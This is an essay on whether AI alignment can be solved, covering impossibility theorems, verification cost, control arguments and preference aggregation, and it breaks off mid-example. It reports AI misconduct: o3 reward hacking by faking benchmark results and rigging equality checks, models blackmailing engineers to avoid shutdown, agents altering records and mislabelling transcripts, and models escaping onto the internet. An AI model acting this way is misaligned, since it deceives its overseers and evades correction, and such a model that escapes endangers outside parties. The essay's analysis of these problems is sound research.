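# Whether AI Alignment Can Be Solved, and How to Work on It Without Knowing

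## What would it mean for alignment to have no solution?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Some writers define it more broadly, as making a system follow human values in general. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, covers both by defining the problem as building machines that faithfully try to do what people want, or "what we ought to want them to do". The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. If one did, people could not check most of its work directly and might be unable to stop it if it pursued something they never intended.

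A small version of the problem already exists. Developers train current systems partly by scoring their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well, but an output can score well without being what the developer wants. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, without doing the computation itself, and disabled the step that would have let the scorer measure its true running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added the words "Please do not cheat" to the instructions, and o3 still planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs, the same rate as without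 them. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. METR's tests give the model no reward, so the cheating is a sign of habits that earlier training had reinforced.

Better training may remove such faults, but some researchers suspect that part of the alignment problem has no solution, which can mean at least six different things.

### Six claims

1. The target is ill-defined. Half of a population wants an AI to permit something and half wants it to forbid it, so "aligned with that population" picks out no behaviour.
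2. No aligned system can exist. A customer orders an assistant that always obeys its user and never helps with a crime, and some users are criminals.
3. An aligned system can exist, but people cannot find it. The right design is one setting of a trillion numbers, and no search that humans know how to run arrives there.
4. People can find one but cannot verify it. Two models behave identically in every test, and only one of them will go on behaving that way afterwards.
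5. People can find and verify one, but not before somebody builds a dangerous system. The method takes forty years to work out and the dangerous system takes five.
6. It costs more than developers will pay. The safe version runs at half the speed, and a rival sells the other one.

Each claim grants what the claims above it deny, so the last is the least pessimistic. The claims also differ in what could change them. A government could alter the timetable or the price, but no amount of money would make a contradictory specification consistent.

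Disagreement between people does not by itself leave the target ill-defined, because a developer can stipulate one, such as doing whatever the user asks within the law. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that difficulties remain even then, because people dispute which target is right, nobody knows quite what they want or what an action will lead to, and the target changes, partly because AI systems change the people who use them. Evidence that these difficulties can be overcome would be a specification, or a fair procedure for arriving at one, that people with conflicting values accept and that still gives answers in cases nobody foresaw.

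One working example would refute the claim that no aligned system can exist, and a proof that the requirements for alignment contradict each other would establish it. Whether either is possible depends on what those requirements are. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, starts by defining the problem as building the preferences of any given human into a smarter machine. Under that definition, mind uploading solves the problem "trivially", by scanning the person and running the copy. The post reasonably calls this solution spurious, but if such copies are possible, then so is a machine with a human's preferences. Strict control is a different requirement. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Is AI alignment impossible*, allows that strict control may be unattainable while people can still build AI that makes the future go much better.

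Some proofs that seem to show no solution exists are only about how hard it is to find one. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a proof that safe policies occupy zero volume in the space of all policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what a system does in each situation. There could still be many safe policies, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers even though they take up no length on the number line. The result would rule out finding a safe policy by chance, but training doesn't choose policies at random, so the evidence that matters is how well training can steer toward safe ones.

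A long record of failure is weaker evidence that a problem has no solution than it may seem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. For decades, most neural networks passed signals between layers through the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function. Researchers then switched to a function that simply returns the larger of its input and zero, which had been available the whole time and worked much better. This example is a reason not to conclude that a solution to alignment is out of reach, and also not to expect one by next year.

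The most direct current evidence is about verification. METR used two methods to find cheating in one set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods caught the same two cases, one caught two more, and the other caught one more, so each missed some of the five known cases. The formula biologists use to estimate a fish population from two catches gives a total of about six, which suggests that both methods missed one. The sample is tiny, and the formula undercounts if some cheating is hard for both methods to spot. METR also warns against being reassured when visible cheating disappears, since a developer who penalises every cheat a monitor catches is also rewarding the cheats it misses. Better evidence would come from tests in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

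Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field, thinks alignment is probably solvable but doubts we have enough time. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". Without it, researchers must succeed on what he calls the first critical try, because a failure at a dangerous level of capability would leave nobody to make a second attempt. Similarly, *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* gives no reason why aligned superintelligence would be impossible in principle, but it calls the whole current approach to AI a dead end for alignment.

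A fix can arrive too late for the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured outputs that mentioned such creatures, and the habit spread to conversations without that personality. OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward, but the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training and had the same habit when it was finished, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The delay did little harm in this case. For more serious faults, researchers would need to measure how early the faults appear in weaker systems, how long a repair takes, and how much time passes between models.

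Researchers call the extra time and money that safety requires the "alignment tax". Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, points out that the tax need not be close to zero. It only has to be low enough that developers facing actual competition don't lose control of their systems, and most of them have their own reasons to avoid that outcome. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes what one developer did when caution would have meant delay. OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system during training. OpenAI noticed after a crash in early July 2026, withdrew the models' access, patched the holes and carried on training. Days later the models found another way to use the same system, and shortly after that they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rogero wrote this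 for MIRI, which wants AI development to stop, and one incident does not establish how much of the tax developers in general will accept. Developers also have a commercial motive to remove reward hacking, because it annoys customers. It persists anyway, which suggests that unwillingness to spend time and money on safety is only part of the explanation.

### What "in principle" means

People who have not separated these claims can argue for a long time without disagreeing. The LessWrong question *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* asked people who had said this about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to explain what they meant by each term. The questioner complained that researchers usually assert that alignment is solvable in one confident sentence, with at most a loose analogy in support, although the whole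 field depends on the claim.

One answer was that alignment is "solvable in principle" if an aligned system exists among all possible mathematical objects, whether or not humans can find it. Another was that it is solvable in principle if some logically possible world contains a solution. The participant who gave this second answer offered a deliberately odd example in which alignment would have been solved only if Abraham Lincoln had survived 1865. Alignment would then still count as solvable in principle, even though nobody alive today could solve it. A participant who pressed for definitions set a much more demanding standard, which was control over the AI's components, as they change over time, that keeps them from causing human extinction with some guaranteed high probability.

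The two answers claim only that an aligned system can exist. The demand for a guarantee concerns what people can find and verify, and how long it holds, so both sides could be entirely right. The Lincoln sense of the phrase is almost no help to a researcher deciding whether to spend ten years on the problem, because an aligned system could be possible even if researchers were certain to fail.

### Every system, or one system

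A second confusion concerns the word "no". Write A(m, s) for "method m makes system s meet the standard". Two denials then look alike:

- No method works for every system: for each m there is some s for which A(m, s) is false.
- No system can be made safe: for each s, A(m, s) is false whatever m is.

The claim that no AI system can be aligned is far stronger than the claim that no single method can align every system. Computer scientists have proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet anyone can check that a program that prints one word and quits will stop. Developers are in a similar position because they choose what to build. They need one system and one method that works on it, and a theorem about all possible systems doesn't rule that out.

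The freedom to choose is limited because the system must also be capable enough to be worth building, and current training must be able to produce it. A simple, checkable program is no help if nobody wants to use it. Every useful system may be among the hard cases, and a proof about the general case cannot establish whether that is so.

Ruling out a worst-case guarantee also leaves open what happens in typical cases. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input or every system in a class, however unusual. Großmann relies on results that rule out general guarantees of this kind, but concedes that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a system can pass an alignment test while pursuing a proxy, or stand-in goal, that leads to catastrophe. The paper acknowledges an optimistic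 reading, in which such proxies exist but nobody has shown that they are likely.

That reading is fair but incomplete, because a rare outcome can become likely when a system is searching for high scores. In one of METR's examples, o3 redefined the equality test in the scoring code so that every comparison came out true. Hardly any program written at random would do this, and no honest programmer would do it by accident. But training for high scores favours whatever scores highest, and this scored very well. The existence of a bad case therefore matters more the harder a system optimises, and experiments can measure how much more.

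### Standards of success

A solution to alignment is a method that meets a stated standard for a stated class of systems. People who disagree about whether one exists often have different standards in mind.

The most demanding standard for a solution is certainty that AI will stay safe for ever. Carlsmith calls a version of this "permanent safety" and does not aim for it. If each year carries the same nonzero chance p of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster for t years is (1 − p)^t, which shrinks towards zero however small p is. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* likens hoping for such a solution to expecting a single paper to settle geopolitical stability.

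A very low failure rate is a weaker requirement than never failing, but heavy use can still produce many failures. Suppose each use of a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63 percent, and a billion uses a day would produce about a thousand failures daily. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a failure does. A thousand bad spreadsheets a day would be a nuisance, but it may be impossible to recover from one system that escapes and copies itself.

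A third standard requires only that the first superintelligent systems be safe enough to help with the next ones. This is close to Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem, which requires that people build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control, and become able to use the agents' main abilities safely. The agents need not share human values perfectly, and people need not hand society over to them. This standard is attractive because risk can then fall from one generation to the next. If the first generation carries a 1 percent chance of disaster and each later one carries half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds 2 percent, however many generations follow. All of this depends on the early systems giving honest and competent help.

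Yudkowsky's standard in MIRI's essay is lower than any of these. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks researchers are not on course to achieve even that. Großmann requires general guarantees across open-ended use, but agrees that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Both are easy to quote as saying that alignment is unsolvable, though their positions have almost nothing in common.

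Whether one result from Anthropic counts as a solution depends on the standard. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's earlier finding that models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic changed its training, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards achieved perfect scores on these evaluations, with no blackmail. Judged by failure rate on those scenarios, this is a solution. But a perfect score does not show that the failure rate is zero. Zero failures in n independent trials rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n, so a thousand clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of three in a thousand. The runs also cover only situations like the ones in the test.

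The same result does not meet the standard of certainty. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog later searched a broader range of simulated workplaces and found other kinds of misconduct, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic describes its training advances as necessary steps, not a completed solution. Under the standard of handing work to better systems, the kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. A victim of blackmail at least notices it, but an AI system that mislabels transcripts while helping with safety research would corrupt the evidence people need to decide whether its successor is safe.

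## What do the impossibility theorems about AI prove?

A misbehaving AI system can corrupt transcripts and test scores, but a mathematical proof that it is safe would not rely on them. Several papers present theorems to show that such a proof is impossible, and a few conclude that nobody can align or contain a powerful AI. Their central theorem is correct, but it is about all possible programs, not the specific one a developer has built.

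### The halting-problem argument

Pick an act that a program must never perform, such as deleting a hospital's patient records. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. It accepts any program and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program will ever delete the records. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Take any program T and any input I. They need have nothing to do with hospitals.
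2. Write a new program B with two instructions. B first simulates T running on I, inside a sealed environment where T cannot touch the records. Then B deletes the records.
3. If T eventually stops, B moves on to its second instruction and deletes the records. If T runs for ever, B never gets that far.
4. Run the checker on B. The answer "yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that T runs for ever.
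5. T and I could be anything, so the checker can now tell whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

Turing's theorem has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that reads a program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. G loops for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When G runs on its own code, H's output is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input.

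An example makes the result less surprising. Suppose T searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops only when it finds one. B then deletes the records if and only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect checker of hospital software would also have to settle open questions in mathematics.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this result. It covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof is nearly the same, except that after simulating T, the new program behaves like some program that has the property instead of deleting anything. Any definition of "aligned" in terms of a program's outputs describes such a property.

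Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the argument to superintelligence in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and its input is the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm then includes the halting problem as a special case, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

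### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that always gives a definite and correct answer, but it is easy to build one that may also answer "don't know". Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states. So a checker could look at what a program has permission to do, answer "safe" if it has no way to alter the patient records, and answer "don't know" otherwise. Every "safe" answer would be correct, but many harmless programs would get "don't know", including all those that need to update the records.

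Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. Keeping the machine switched off would prevent harm but would not meet the definition. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people cannot control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

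Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that formal verification works on highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't support. Their own illustration, the busy beaver, has since become less discouraging. A busy beaver is a small abstract machine that writes as many marks as possible on a blank tape before it stops. The best five-state machine known when they wrote, found in 1989, writes 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, but there were about forty others that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them in a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the 1989 machine as the champion. The general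 problem remains undecidable, and a five-state machine is minute beside a neural network, so the example shows only that people can sometimes answer a particular case of an undecidable question.

The best-developed reply is to design AI systems so that we can determine whether they are aligned. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but emphasize that it is about arbitrary programs. They propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

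Their example is halting. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. Safety does not always carry over in this way. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues showing that a user can combine individually safe answers to obtain harmful information. A developer who builds from verified parts therefore needs a safety property that survives combination, but for many kinds of harm nobody has one.

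Halting matters to Melo and colleagues because it lets them add a judge, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Once the system halts, the judge checks the result, and a harmless default replaces anything it rejects. The combined system therefore never releases an output that the judge would reject, whatever the network inside is like. But if the system never halts, the judge may have nothing to check. Developers already cut a language model off after a set number of steps, but an agent runs the model in a loop, feeding its outputs back in, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore require the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example with a counter, and suggest about 32 final states at most, so that human specialists could study each one.

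Requiring a program to halt does not in itself make it safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A program can delete a hospital's records and then halt, and an agent could start a second program elsewhere before its own counter runs out. Most of the difficulty now lies in the judge, which would have to recognise a harmful output, often from consequences that unfold much later.

A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve. A system that reads L bits of input has 2^L possible inputs. At 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

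### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single, fixed, finite machine can be checked in principle, but he replies to Melo and colleagues that a self-improving AI won't stay fixed. It could become any of an unlimited range of finite machines, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety condition, whether the condition holds across all finite structures.

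He then treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next step will change its safety status. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property of keeping one's status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can be permanently certified only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that a truly general AI therefore never can be.

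The theorem holds, but this conclusion does not follow from it. In a simple counterexample, each program prints one number, the rule adds 2 to that number, and a program is unsafe if it prints 7 or prints nothing. The rule turns a program that prints 5 into one that prints 7, so the theorem applies. But if we start from a program that prints 0, its successors print 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Their behaviour never stops changing, yet anyone can see that none of them will print 7.

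Real self-improvement will be far harder to analyse than adding 2. But developers can choose the rule as well as the starting program. They could let a system adopt a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses two drawbacks of this option, which are that the system has to wait while the proof is checked and must give up safe improvements whose proofs are too long.

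He also argues that using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem. To judge everything a general AI might do, the supervisor must be just as general, which makes it equally hard to verify. It would then need its own supervisor, and however many are added, the last one remains unverified. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on one AI's opinion of another. It is less serious if the supervisor only checks proofs, because a program can check a proof without being able to find it, and such a program can be small enough for people to verify.

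Another theorem in the paper shows that, for any list of tests fixed in advance, some unsafe system passes them all. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on the listed inputs and badly on every other input, so a single test outside the list would expose it. A system that misbehaved on only one rare input would be much harder to catch. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that whether a particular AI is like that is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

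### The cost of checking

The halting problem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Today's language models have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not prevent us from checking them. Agarwal (2026) makes this point in *No Certificate for Alignment* and says the relevant obstacle for such models is the time that checking takes.

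Many neural networks are made of units that either pass a signal on or output zero. A network with 100 such units can have up to 2^100 combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10^30, and a checker may have to consider a large share of them. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no method can verify such properties for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Particular networks can still be easy to verify, and existing tools handle moderate-sized ones.

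Agarwal combines this result with a second one, about evidence, to show that a checker cannot be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in polynomial time. Any two of these properties are possible together. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. A checker that covers only a limited region of inputs can be sound and tractable, but it certifies nothing outside that region. A checker that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable, but it is useless because it also certifies every misaligned system.

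The argument about evidence uses a toy system with one parameter, θ. The system outputs 1 for every input above θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a checker that never tries an input in that interval cannot tell them apart. More tests narrow the gaps between tested inputs, but n tests on the range from 0 to 1 always leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

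This reasoning assumes that the checker has access only to the system's outputs. In the toy case, anyone who can read the parameter sees "0.04" and immediately knows the answer, so a sound, complete and fast checker exists. Developers can read their models' parameters, but billions of parameters are much harder to interpret than one. An outside auditor who can only send queries faces the problem Agarwal describes.

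Agarwal's own experiment used the network's parameters. Its method, interval bound propagation, uses the weights to calculate limits on the output for a whole box of inputs at once, which covers infinitely many inputs without testing any. On a network with 32 hidden units, it certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region where the output was supposed to be at least 0.5. For the full region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. The network was right at only 95 percent of the points on a test grid, so some of the uncertified boxes may have contained real errors. Even so, the experiment shows how fast, sound methods usually fail, by producing limits too loose to be useful.

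*The Alignment Trap* presents a more sweeping set of barriers, but several depend on assumptions that do not describe real systems. The soundest concerns checking whether a policy is perfectly safe. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. Checking that is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

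The paper extends this conclusion to practical tolerances such as one failure in a billion, but its proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m. That threshold is about one in 10^30 for 100-bit inputs and smaller for longer ones. At a tolerance of one in a billion, ordinary random testing works for inputs of any length. By the 3/n rule, about three billion runs without a failure would rule out a higher failure rate, though this would offer little protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures.

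The proof that safe policies occupy zero volume contains a mistake. It defines a safety margin that varies continuously with a network's parameters, and counts the network as safe if the margin reaches some threshold. But if the margin is above the threshold, any small enough change to the parameters leaves it above the threshold. Every such network is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, and together they occupy more than zero volume. In the paper's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold, which is also evidence against the claim because random sampling would almost never hit a set with zero volume.

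Another calculation puts safe policies at a vanishing fraction of all policies, but it assumes that exactly one policy is safe, even though a polite refusal alone can take thousands of forms. A further argument is that a system needs more than a million real-world samples to learn to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. This assumes that the system can't learn in other ways, such as from simulations or written warnings.

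Some hardness results concern models designed to be hard to check. Großmann describes a proof by Ball and colleagues (2026) that there can be language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. No developer would build such a model on purpose, but a saboteur might, so results like this matter most when somebody has a motive to hide a fault.

### The cost of agreement

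Other research studies how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what is good. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) introduces the idea with Alice, a person, and Rob, a robot. They have different starting beliefs about a task and want to estimate how good its outcome will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice sends Rob her estimate. Rob rules out every situation in which she would have sent a different one, revises his own estimate and sends it to her. They continue until their estimates are very likely to be within some small distance ε of each other.

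Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this to N agents and M objectives. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational, honest and unlimited in computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

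Whether that is a lot depends on how many agents have to agree. Leaving aside the constant factor, 100 agents with 10 objectives and an ε of 0.01 would need about 660,000 bits, which is less data than a typical photograph. Eight billion people would need around 500 million terabytes. For one natural class of methods, the number of bits needed also grows with the number of possible states of the task, which can be enormous.

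Nayebi calculates that, for two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose standards of agreement, one particular method would need at most about 10 to the power of 10^13 basic operations. A better method could need far fewer. He also proves a minimum for methods of the same type, which can miss a rare but important state unless they take a huge number of samples. He infers that some reward hacking is inevitable when a task has very many states, and that people should concentrate their oversight on the dangerous states.

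The model leaves out several things that would make alignment harder, such as deception. It also requires every agent to agree with every other, which alignment may not need. Societies settle many questions by voting or delegation while most people go on disagreeing. Agreement isn't sufficient either, since a system can share its users' estimate of what is good and still do something else. Nayebi concludes that alignment is "tractable in principle" if people limit the number of objectives and exploit the structure of the task. In follow-up work he proposes a small set of values intended to make an AI accept correction and shutdown.

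### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that puts a limit on how likely the AI is to cause them. Rice's theorem implies that no checker works for every program, but it doesn't rule out this narrower approach, because the verifier may reject any system for which nobody supplies a proof.

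The limit holds only if the model and the specification are right. Großmann objects that assuming a sufficiently accurate model of an open, changing world is assuming a lot, and elsewhere gives an example of how such a model could fail. An AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. The work seems harmless because nobody knows that a pathogen in the wild relies on a very similar interaction, but it would help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. Anyone relying on a proof based on current knowledge would have approved the project.

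Let p be the upper limit on the probability of harm if the model is right, and q the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The probability of harm is then at most p + q. If p is one in a million and q is 1 percent, the guarantee only limits the probability of harm to slightly more than 1 percent, and a better proof would hardly lower that limit. The approach therefore suits tasks for which people can write down an accurate model, such as controlling a machine whose physics they understand. It is much less useful for an AI that gives advice on politics.

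### Arguments that control must fail

*On Controllability of AI* relies on impossibility results of this kind, but Yampolskiy's wider case is an informal argument:

1. To control a superintelligence, people would have to be able to contain it and to verify that it is safe.
2. Nobody can do either of these things in general.
3. Therefore nobody can control a superintelligence.

The second premise is true of arbitrary programs, but the conclusion follows only if it is true of every superintelligence anyone could build. Yampolskiy would need a further premise, that any system capable enough to count as a superintelligence is also too complex to verify. That is plausible for systems trained as they are today, since nobody can read most of what their parameters encode, but no theorem proves it for every possible design. The first premise is also open to question, because partial containment with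 partial verification might be enough.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox in which a person orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. If the AI obeys the order, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. This shows that no system can carry out every order a person can put into words, because some orders contradict themselves. An AI that pointed out the contradiction would not be out of control in any sense that matters.

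His most practical point is about the burden of proof. He observes that nobody has proved that the control problem has a solution, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. The lack of such a proof is not evidence of impossibility, since people usually show that a machine is possible by building one. His point is stronger against a developer who wants to deploy a dangerous system on the assumption that someone will find a solution.

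Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a stronger claim, that AI able to maintain itself without people would eventually cause human extinction however well its makers designed it. Their argument does not require the AI to have hostile goals, or any goals at all. In outline:

1. Self-sufficient machinery makes and replaces its own parts, and the parts vary.
2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last or to be copied, and those variants become more common.
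3. Over time, the machinery therefore changes the environment to suit artificial parts.
4. Artificial parts thrive in conditions that would kill people.
5. Any control system can detect and correct only a small fraction of the machinery's effects, so it cannot stop this process for ever.

The first two premises describe evolution by natural selection, which needs variations that pass from one generation to the next. Digital systems can suppress such variations far better than living things. A machine can check each copy of its software against the original with a 256-bit checksum, which would miss about one random error in 10^77. Physical parts wear and differ in ways that a checksum cannot detect, so premise 1 is stronger for factories than for code.

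Premise 4 needs more support than Landry and Ellen give it. They point out that computer chips tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies, and need no oxygen. But a machine that can work in a vacuum can usually work in air too, and wide tolerances give it less reason to change the air. The premise would be more convincing if it were about competition for land or energy, which machines and people both need.

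Premise 5 is true, but a control system doesn't have to track everything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual molecules, because it measures the one quantity that matters and corrects it faster than it drifts. Landry and Ellen can answer that nobody has a list of all the quantities on which human survival depends, and that the machinery may create new dangers faster than anyone adds them to the list. Their conclusion therefore depends on how quickly harmful changes build up and how quickly a control system could find and reverse them, and they don't estimate either speed.

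## Is there a definite target for AI to be aligned with?

Even a perfect method of checking AI systems would need a description of what to check for. Some critics argue that "human values" cannot supply one, so alignment fails before any engineering starts. They give three reasons: people's preferences do not combine into a single ranking, nobody can infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, and AI systems may change the values by which people judge them.

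The word "alignment" covers several targets. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can conflict when, for example, a man asks a chatbot at two in the morning to write an angry letter of resignation. His instruction is to write the letter, but his intention may be to get better treatment from his manager, and it is probably in his interests to wait until morning. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, acknowledges that no definition of alignment is universally accepted. A developer can still pick a definition, so the critics need to show that every choice has problems.

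### Combining many people's preferences

Developers train most chatbots partly on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model (a program that scores answers by how well people would like them), and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. Three annotators might rank three answers like this, from best to worst:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
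- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer answer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

Majority voting is only one rule, and another might do better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about every rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions, which in plain words are:

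1. The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always matches.
5. How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

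Training on human feedback typically gives up the fifth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Adding a paraphrase of one answer can change which answer wins. If an answer gets one point each time an annotator prefers it to another answer, and three annotators prefer A to B while two prefer B to A, then A wins by 3 points to 2. When we add B′, a paraphrase of B that all five rank just below B, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B′ gets 2. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so, as Halpern and colleagues warn, a reward model can reflect how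 many paraphrases happened to be in the sample.

Many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice. That amounts to a different voting rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and in this example it ranks A first again. A step that looks like data cleaning has therefore decided which answer the chatbot learns to give. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box".

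None of this rules out a reasonable target. A cycle among three answers requires each of them to be somebody's last choice, so if all the annotators agree that B is not the worst, majority voting among an odd number of them cannot cycle. Even when three people rank three answers at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. A chatbot has far more than three possible answers, which makes a cycle somewhere much more likely, but people's tastes are not random. Arrow's framework also ignores how strongly people feel, and rules that use this information can avoid his result.

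Some comparisons remain definite despite the theorem. If a fourth answer explained how to poison a reservoir and all three annotators ranked it last, Arrow's third condition would require the group to rank it last too, however it ranked A, B and C. A target can therefore have a definite worst outcome even if it has no definite best one.

This is a good reason to accept approximate agreement, at least for preventing catastrophe. Großmann agrees that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but he cites a difficulty found by Gao and colleagues, who trained systems against an imperfect reward model and measured the results with a better one. Performance first improved and then fell as the optimisation got stronger, so an approximate target may be good enough only up to a certain strength of optimisation.

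### One person's judgements can also conflict

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) worries that there may be no satisfactory trade-off to find, even for a designer who knows everybody's preferences. He sets aside Arrow's theorem, which people often cite against giving an AI a single objective. He writes that its constraints "may not apply to AI systems", which might, for instance, be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

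He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. A rough version of one theorem, with numbers added for illustration, starts with 1,000 very happy people, each with a welfare of 100.

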